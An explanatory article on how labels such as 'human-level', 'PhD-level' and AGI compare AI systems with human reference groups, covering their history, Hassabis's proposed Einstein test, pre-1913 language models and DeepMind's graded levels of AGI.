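# Naming and Defining AI Capability Levels by Reference to Human Experts

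## What does a label such as "expert-level AI" compare?

A capability label is a name for how able an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Most labels in common use, such as "human-level", "expert-level", "PhD-level" and "superhuman", summarize how well an AI system does certain things compared with one or more people. These people are the reference group. A domain is a field of ability in which the AI and the reference group can be compared, such as mathematics or project management.

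Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only drives a car. Authors define it differently, and according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, some people avoid the term because it is so ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a human baseline is the score that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a system's score of 80% is far above or far below what a doctor or lawyer would achieve.

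AI systems also tend to be far above human level in some domains and below it in others. The blog essay *Humanitas ex machina* notes that technologists often call this profile "jagged". According to AISafety.info, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is at least human-level at every task.

### The five parts

If a company announces an "expert-level" medical AI, a hospital manager considering buying it would first need to know which experts it is being compared with. They might be newly qualified doctors, specialists with twenty years of practice, or the best diagnostician in the country. She would also need to know which domains the comparison covers, since reading scans, diagnosing from written notes and calming a frightened patient are different abilities.

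If the system beats the specialists at scans but loses to them at taking a patient's history, she also needs a combination rule, which turns results in many domains into one verdict. Rules such as "better in all", "better in most" and "better on average" can lead to different verdicts on the same system. She also needs to know the working conditions: how long the AI and the doctors had for each case, which tools and records they could use, what each case cost, and how many copies of the AI were running at once. Finally, she needs to know what evidence the company has, which may be an exam score, a trial on a hospital ward, a record of finished work, or only its own opinion.

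Every capability label has these five parts, even if the speaker doesn't state them, because nobody can make the comparison without settling each one. If the speaker leaves one out, the listener fills it in, and two listeners may fill it in differently without noticing.

AGI is a similar case. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the prominent definitions by two criteria: whether the AI must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and which tasks count. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together, these criteria allow eight possible meanings, without yet specifying which humans, at what cost, or on what evidence. The paper concludes that neither industry nor academia agrees on what the term means.

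### What "human-level" leaves open

The phrase "human-level" by itself specifies none of the five parts. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, roughly defined human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, then listed the questions this definition left unanswered.

Labels such as "expert-level AI" compare a machine with a reference group of humans, but the choice of group varies. AISafety.info takes "human-level" to mean able to solve most of the cognitive problems that an average human can solve, while Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* puts "full" AGI at or above top human expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. These standards are very far apart. The median adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a merger agreement, so a machine could match the median adult and be useless in medicine or law. If the standard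 is the working professional, the reference group changes with the task, from radiologists to lawyers, for example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) acknowledges this about a test made up of vocational exams for a long list of jobs. Probably no single human could pass them all, although many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. The comparison could also be with a team, which is a harder standard still because, as AI Impacts observes, organised groups routinely outperform individuals.

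People also disagree about which domains the comparison covers. According to AI Impacts, "human-level" often means that an AI has the economically valuable skills of a human, but people also use the term for something much narrower, such as the ability to do further AI research. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term then came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

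The meaning of "human-level" depends on how the label combines different skills. If it means at least as good as a human at every skill, then the first machine to qualify will be much better than a human at many of them, because it will have reached human level at some skills earlier than others. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) gives arithmetic as the obvious example, and complains that the phrase suggests an AI competing with people on an even footing when it describes one we would usually call extremely superhuman. The phrase could instead mean "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. AI Impacts considers this reading but sets it aside as hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might count as superhuman.

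Requiring AI to match humans at every skill also causes problems. Some diners will always prefer a human waiter, and AI Impacts thinks it would be too demanding to withhold the label "human-level" for that reason. It also imagines AI replacing every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If such AI doesn't count as human-level, AI could replace all human workers without ever reaching human level, but counting it means deciding how much worse the haircuts can be.

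That example is partly about cost, which is one of the working conditions. Whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level depends on whether the definition limits cost. Grace distinguishes a machine that matches human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so at the price of a human. The first could plausibly come years earlier, though people often imagine the two arriving together. AI Impacts thinks the first idea is useful for asking whether an AI might acquire resources by illicit means, and the second for questions about jobs and economic growth. Speed and the number of copies are also working conditions. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of quoted definitions, includes the 2024 description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He described millions of copies, each working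 at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

Evidence that an AI system has reached expert level could come from a test or a job. Mitchell worries that a machine with a human-like score on the bar exam may not be able to do what a person with that score can do. Davis, writing for the OECD, says this is because people designed these tests to distinguish between humans, assuming that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Davis adds that jobs can also be hard to use for comparison, though they seem safer as evidence, because a new technology often transforms the whole process it enters instead of doing what people did before. There may then be no unchanged job left to compare.

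One response, which has circulated on internet forums about AI risk, is to stop saying "human-level". Critics of the phrase argue that it suggests a single scale of ability with a threshold at which everything changes, whereas human intelligence covers a wide range and has many dimensions. An AI could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. They say the phrase also encourages people to dismiss a system because it cannot do something people can, such as invent a new salsa recipe, or because it still loses to the best human player of some game, a standard that no person could meet across the board. And because the phrase is so vague, some listeners take it to mean consciousness, the one thing they believe all humans share, and conclude that the danger begins when machines become conscious. Defenders reply that the phrase is still useful in hypothetical discussions for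 describing a system that is neither obviously worse nor obviously better than people across a broad range of tasks.

The general technique is older than this dispute. *Taboo Your Words* describes a group of futurists who are pleased to agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. The essay proposes banning the term "artificial intelligence" from their discussion, so that each has to describe what they expect without it.

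### Where the habit came from

People have compared machines with humans since the field began. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing offered as a working rule that the ACE, an early computer, could do any job that a human computer could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time. Human computers were people who calculated by following fixed rules, so Turing was comparing the machine with a particular occupation, and he specified how much faster it would be.

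Three years later, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He already saw the jagged profile as a difficulty, because a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose to pass as a man. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after about thirty seconds and is 100 too low.

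The British mathematician Irving John Good raised the standard from passing for a person to surpassing every person. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He needed this high standard because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that met it could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones.

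Researchers in these decades often treated ability in one domain, usually chess, as representative of ability in the rest. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and that Good still treated a grandmaster-strength program as a sign of near-ultraintelligence in 1976. Machines passed the best human players in the late 1990s, but comparable ability in the other domains did not follow.

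In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the other extreme, a comparison with the whole labour market. Under his "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI notes that he later loosened the test to require only that AI be able to automate a job, whether or not anyone had done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

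The term "AGI" came into use at around the same time. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on military technology, but AI researchers did not notice. Ben Goertzel recounts in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) used it as the book's title, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In the 2011 post, Goertzel wrote that the term was catching on reasonably well, but he granted that "general" was a problem because no real-world intelligence is totally general. According to Mitchell, the term succeeded because some researchers felt their colleagues had narrowed the field to single tasks such as chess, and they wanted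 a name for the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at everyone else's work.

People who survey experts about the future of AI then needed wording that all respondents would read the same way. In 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom avoided both "AGI" and the notion of a general "human-level", and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues kept the name for their 2016 survey but changed the definition. In 2018, OpenAI put a definition of AGI in its charter. The table compares these definitions and the earlier ones on each of the five parts.

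| Definition | Reference group | Domains | Combination rule | Working conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, 1950 | A person answering in writing | Whatever the interrogator asks about | One overall judgement | Typed questions, five minutes | How often the interrogator is wrong |
| Ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Any person, however clever | Intellectual activities | Far better in all | Not stated | Not stated |
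| Employment test, 2005 | People employed in each job | Paid jobs | Fraction of jobs | Not stated | Acceptable performance of the job |
| HLMI, 2014 survey | A "typical human" | Human professions | At least as good in most | Not stated | Not stated |
| HLMI, 2016 survey | Human workers | Every task | Better in all | Unaided, and cheaper than workers | Not stated |
| AGI, OpenAI charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Better in most | Highly autonomous | Not stated |

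Only the oldest row has no gaps, because Turing tested something narrower, whether a machine can pass for a person. That can be harder than outperforming one, just as, in AISafety.info's comparison, it is harder to walk exactly like a turtle than to walk faster than one. Even a filled cell can be unclear. A typical human cannot practise most professions, so respondents to the 2014 survey had to guess whether "typical" meant the typical person or the typical member of each profession.

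### Why people compare AI with people at all

The simplest reason to use "expert-level" is that it takes two words, while a specification with all five parts takes a paragraph. The comparison is also familiar. Most people have been treated by a doctor or taught by a teacher and have some idea of what such a person can do, while a benchmark score means little to anyone who does not know the benchmark. Some researchers have a more principled reason, which is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this view to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and to Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who built a graded scale of AGI levels.

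People also use these labels because they suggest what a system could do in the world. Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for (quoted in Brynjolfsson 2022). Keep the Future Human grants that its own labels are reductive, but uses them because they correspond to thresholds in AI's effects on society. MIRI adopted Nilsson's test as a working definition in 2013, reasoning that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. It expected to choose a new working definition within twenty years, as AGI drew nearer.

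## What do labels that name Einstein, Nobel laureates or PhDs claim?

Some capability labels name a famous person, a prize or a degree instead of a broad group such as "workers". In a well-known use of Einstein's name, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a 2008 essay that people picture intelligence as a line running from the village idiot to Einstein, because in daily life they never deal with a mind outside that range. He drew a longer line that also included a mouse and a chimpanzee, and he placed the village idiot and Einstein very close together, because their brains have the same parts and differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's. If that is right, a machine that has progressed from mouse to village idiot has nearly reached Einstein, and there is no particular reason for its progress to stop there.

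Yudkowsky uses "Einstein-level" to mean a position on a single scale of intelligence, and his argument that human levels lie close together depends on that scale. Chess fits this picture badly. In 1967 the program Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of an ordinary amateur, but it took another thirty years for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Yudkowsky could answer that chess is one skill and his scale measures general intelligence, but the scale then gives no way to place Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov and could do nothing else.

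### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's name for a single achievement. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that at an AI conference in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity. Einstein completed this theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

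A group of researchers has worked out a fuller protocol for tests of this kind. The developers first hand over the system's architecture, specification and training procedure. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough only after that, so nobody can build a system around a particular one, such as relativity. Hassabis's test lacks this protection because he named the theory and the year. The committee gathers everything people knew before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test.

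The testers then state the problem that puzzled scientists at the time, such as the behaviour of light, but they must not stress clues whose importance is clear only in hindsight. A second team acts as the system's research assistant and supplies the result of any experiment it requests that people could have carried out in that period. The run ends when the system reports that it has finished, asserts a wrong answer, or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

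Einstein would have failed under that rule. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory with the wrong equations in 1913, and that Einstein at first believed only details remained. He needed two more years, and the first of the four papers he submitted in November 1915 still contained errors. A fairer rule would let the system take back a wrong theory. The testers would then have to decide how many theories it may submit, because they know the right answer and a system that keeps guessing might eventually hit it. The protocol leaves open the limits on time and resources, and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass.

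### What a 1911 cutoff leaves to discover

Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, doubts that a large language model (LLM), a system that learns by predicting text, could do what Einstein did. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: finding a rule from many cases (induction), working out what follows from a rule (deduction), and inventing an explanation for something surprising (abduction).

The data gave little basis for inducing a new theory in this case. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which they attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet is a much smaller change than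 giving up flat space.

Zahavy is more optimistic about deduction and thinks a modern LLM could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and even find the mistake of 1913. He does not think it could come up with the assumptions. The central one is the equivalence principle, which says that the effects of gravity and acceleration are the same within a small region. It occurred to Einstein in 1907, when he imagined that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. On Zahavy's account, Einstein got there by imagining a physical sensation, and a system with only text has no sensations to draw on.

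This matters for the choice of cutoff year. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper on how gravity affects light, so a complete library of physics up to 1911 contains it. If Zahavy is right, a system could get a good part of the way from that library to general relativity by deduction. It might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that made Einstein's work impressive. A cutoff of 1906 would test that leap better but would leave the system much more to do.

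Zahavy's stronger claim, that LLMs are structurally incapable of such leaps, is less convincing. He supports it mainly with the history of one discovery and Einstein's own recollections, and he reports no experiment on a model. Einstein recalled that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which is evidence that a person can reach the principle without words. It doesn't show that nobody could reach it with words, and the thought experiment itself can be stated in a sentence.

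In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) identify a different missing ability and see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. Their examples include an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable found. Both results are in mathematics, where Zahavy does not claim that a system needs physical sensation, so they do not refute his argument about physics.

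Shalyt and colleagues argue that new ideas are easy to generate when a system can search widely, but that it is hard to judge how much effort an idea will take and whether it will lead to anything experimenters can test. Top physicists judge this by intuition and rarely write it down as a procedure, so AI systems have little to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a physics discovery by successfully introducing a new principle or a new mathematical framework.

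### Attempts to withhold the answer

Nobody can give the Einstein test to an ordinary LLM, because its training data includes material about Einstein. Disguising the question is not enough to fix this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the established picture, using both historical and invented pairs. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials with the real names in place, but in only 48% with every name replaced, which is no better than guessing.

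Relativity was the exception. The model still picked it every time because it could recognise the expression 1/√(1 − v²), whatever the surrounding symbols were called. Einstein's work is so famous that it may be one of the worst subjects for a test that only works if the system wasn't trained on the answer.

The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. The developer Michael Hla did this with GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters. He trained it first on about 22 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text, nominally all from before 1900, and then on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on experimental results that contradict nineteenth-century physics. The model is given evidence about the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation or radioactive decay and has to reason through why the physics in its training text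 cannot explain the observations. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation and refers readers to a later version that did better.

That score is weak evidence of discovery. Hla chose those three phenomena because we now know they mattered, whereas a physicist in 1899 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. Rewarding the model for reasoning well about them gives it some of this hindsight. The model may also have trained on later text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate line of models that Hla trained strictly on pre-1900 text, and notes that the standard 22-billion-token base includes some later material. The version that scored 0.58 appears to descend from the standard base.

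Later knowledge has leaked into larger projects too. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie can nevertheless identify the US president in 1936. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, and took considerable care to keep later knowledge out.

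They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from the scanned books, and they built the model's vocabulary from the old text alone. Teaching a model to answer questions can also leak modern knowledge, because developers normally use answers from modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from a particular pre-1913 source, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people then checked them for leaked knowledge.

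To check whether text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues measured the probability TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to events from every period. They acknowledge, however, that removing every leak from scanned historical text remains difficult.

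Their purpose was to support research on history and language. They did not ask the model to produce general relativity, and it would have had little chance of doing so. They compared several historical models with a modern one on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC has an easy and a harder set of questions from school science exams. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

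| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, harder | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Luo and colleagues point out that unfamiliar modern wording explains some of the gap. But a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions is not a serious candidate for discovering general relativity, and its failure to do so would be no evidence about what AI in general can do.

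The shortage of data may be hard to fix. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as much text as Luo and colleagues collected. Their collection is also in the wrong language for this purpose, since Einstein published in German and the mathematics of curved spaces that he needed came largely from papers in German and French. Papers from the Royal Society Corpus, their dedicated collection of scientific writing, make up 0.13% of the tokens, though the digitized books also contain some science. Nobody has assembled "all knowledge up to 1911". Einstein read far less than that, but it may still be too little text for the way developers currently train models.

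Tests set in invented worlds can avoid both the leaks and the shortage. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving an AI system an artificial world with hidden laws and checking whether it can find a simple theory of that world. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach, splitting the path from observation to prediction into four steps and testing each separately. The paper presents this as a test of the ordinary working path of physics and does not claim to reproduce its revolutionary moments. Controlling more of what the system knows in this way also makes the result less relevant to a comparison with Einstein.

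### What a pass or a fail would show

Hassabis would count a pass as AGI, but his definition of AGI is much wider. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says that AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, "And I mean all". He also complained in the New Delhi proposal that current systems are inconsistent and sometimes fail at simple mathematics. A system that found general relativity could still be unable to manage a project, follow a conversation between four people or learn a new job.

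In another interview, Hassabis said AI clearly lacks the ability to invent hypotheses, and asked whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented the game. He may be assuming that any system with this ability will also have the easier ones. Researchers once made the same assumption about chess and were wrong.

Elon Musk objected that the test is too hard. According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a weak source because it is a repost, he argued that Einstein was the great exception among humans and that a machine that matched him would be a superintelligence. He is right that Einstein was an exception. Thousands of physicists had access to much the same knowledge in 1911, and almost none of them was close to general relativity, so a system could fail the test and still have human-level general ability. A columnist in El País similarly asks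 where such tests leave the other 8.3 billion people, and recommends that we resign ourselves to being ordinary.

Musk's second point doesn't follow, because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense spans virtually all domains and a discovery in physics covers only one. The test is too narrow to establish superintelligence, and it is also too hard to detect ordinary human ability. A clean pass would still be extraordinary, because it would show that an AI system can create a theory of the first rank.

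Another test comes closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI. A bright person from the 1930s, brought to the present, could learn to program in Python without much trouble. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asks whether Talkie can do the same and concludes that it can't, or not really. Failure counts for more on this test because the comparison is with a capable person rather than a once-in-a-century one, although a larger model trained on the same text might do better.

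Testing a model on discoveries that nobody has made yet avoids the problem of leaked answers, but Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders cannot search the training data of most LLMs, and so cannot verify that a finding is new. It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the model made the discovery. For example, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity in November 2026 after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

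He reports that the approach gives finite answers where such calculations usually produce infinities, and that it reproduces the known formula for the entropy of black holes. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of speculative physics, called it a publicity stunt. Even if other physicists accept the theory, they would have to work out how much of the idea was Chandrasekaran's before counting it as a pass for the AI.

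### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise. In the 2024 essay where he describes "powerful AI", he gives a list of properties instead. People often quote only the first, but there are six:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
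- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it is more skilled at this than the most capable humans.
- People can give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it carries them out on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
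- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each far faster than a human.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some groups of them may specialise.

Amodei summarizes all this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The Nobel Prize is a looser standard than it sounds, because there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, and the committees reward achievements, which depend on luck and persistence as well as intelligence. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" at mathematics probably means as good as the best mathematicians. "Most relevant fields" also allows the AI to be weaker than a laureate in some fields, and Amodei does not say how much weaker.

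The speed and number of copies matter at least as much as the comparison to Nobel laureates. A million copies working at ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, would do ten million years of human thinking in a year. Only about a thousand people have won a Nobel Prize since 1901, so there has never been a comparable group whose achievements could serve as a guide. A million fast copies of a competent chemist might change the chemical industry more than one brilliant AI chemist working at human speed. Amodei notes that the copies may still have to wait for physical processes. Thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster, for example.

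People who repeat the phrase "country of geniuses" sometimes make it stronger. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, writes of "a country of Einsteins sitting in a data center". He doubts that current methods will produce it. He thinks they produce something like an A+ student, who answers other people's questions very well, while science advances through people who ask questions nobody else has thought of.

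More copies don't obviously supply the judgement that Shalyt and colleagues find missing. A million copies would produce more questions than one, but a person or one of the copies would still have to recognise the good ones.

### Degrees and job titles

When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic. The last description fits a panel of experts, one for each subject, rather than any one person with a PhD. A doctorate takes years of work on one narrow subject, and a person with a PhD in medieval history is usually no better at chemistry than anyone else.

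The label also leaves out what the experts are doing. People who hear "PhD-level" may think of someone who can answer very hard questions, or of someone who can do original research, which is what universities award the degree for. The evidence that AI can do the first is strong. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers checked, they found small errors in some of their own calculations.

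It is less clear whether models match PhDs at research. In another experiment that Sky News Arabia describes, a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and write a paper together. The models finished a draft within hours, and people spent weeks checking it. The physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying. Doctoral students often rely on a supervisor for this at first, but have to develop it before working alone.

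Thirteen months after the "PhD-level expert", OpenAI announced an "automated research intern". This label names a job rather than a rank, and OpenAI defined the job fairly precisely in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The system performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI concluded from its own measurements that it had reached this goal.

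Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, so whether the agents meet it largely depends on how much help "human direction" allows. Many human interns also need someone to step in during the day, so the title may be fair. But these figures don't support a manager's expectation that an agent can be given a problem on Monday and deliver the answer on Thursday without help.

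## How do graded scales turn human comparison into levels?

A job title such as "research intern" marks a single point of comparison with people. A graded scale marks several in order, each with its own condition, so people can discuss how much progress a system has made as well as whether it has reached a given point. The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, rates systems on two dimensions: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

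| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
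| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 0 is for software that isn't AI, so it depends on what counts as AI and involves no comparison with people. A calculator belongs there even though it beats everyone at arithmetic. At level 1, the system is compared with an unskilled person. From level 2 on, it is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so the step from level 1 to level 2 both raises the standard and changes the reference group.

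The higher levels are less evenly spaced than they appear from the numbers. In a profession with a million members, a system at the 99th percentile, the threshold for level 4, could still be worse than ten thousand of them, while a level 5 system would be worse than none. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at level 4, even though it beat the world champion, and the later chess program Stockfish at level 5. They call their placements approximate.

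"Levels of AGI" calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. Such a system has to outperform every human, which is a weaker condition than Bostrom's requirement that it greatly outperform them. The paper adds that it might also do things no person can do, such as communicating with animals.

Older descriptions of the scale call level 4 "Virtuoso". In the September 2025 version, Morris and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional", which they think describes the level better.

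The scale helps sort out disagreements about AGI, because two people who disagree about whether it exists may have in mind standards up to three levels apart. Some researchers claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that usage at level 1. Legg uses the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which fits level 2 best, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits level 4.

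### Who counts as a skilled adult

Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, where they would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a good reason for comparing systems with skilled people: employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly selected humans.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's level. Suppose that one adult in a thousand can read a chest X-ray professionally. A system that matches the weakest of these readers would be in the top 0.1% of all adults, which satisfies level 4, but at the bottom among skilled adults, which fails level 2.

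A program's level also depends on how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. For chess, the comparison group could be everyone who knows the rules, everyone who belongs to a club, or everyone who holds a title. A program could be at the 99th percentile of the first group and below the median of the last. Morris and colleagues don't say how much skill is enough, and they don't always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled people. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people can't draw well. A comparison with working illustrators might have given a different level.

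Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use, so their ratings may not match the results most users get. They note that DALL-E 2, for example, may be only "Competent" in practice because most users find it hard to write the prompts that produce its best pictures.

### How many tasks are "most"

To reach a level, a general system must meet the threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged leading language models "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

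"Levels of AGI" does not firmly set what proportion of tasks counts as "most". It states that passing the majority of a future AGI benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but it also suggests the proportion will be very high, though probably below 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks would be "Competent AGI" if a majority is enough, and "Emerging AGI" if the requirement is 90%.

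Any percentage also depends on how the testers divide work into tasks. Writing software could count as one task or two hundred, and a list with two hundred coding tasks and five social ones would favour a good programmer with no social skills. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks and want tasks that people value in real life. They leave open whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be required. They don't propose a benchmark, because they think people from many organisations and disciplines need to help choose the tasks.

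### Degrees of generality

The table has only two columns for breadth, and many systems fall between them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasts of a system's impact need to take the degree into account. Above a zero point for systems that can't do anything, they distinguish five:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer this ability even to similar tasks. AlphaGo is their example.
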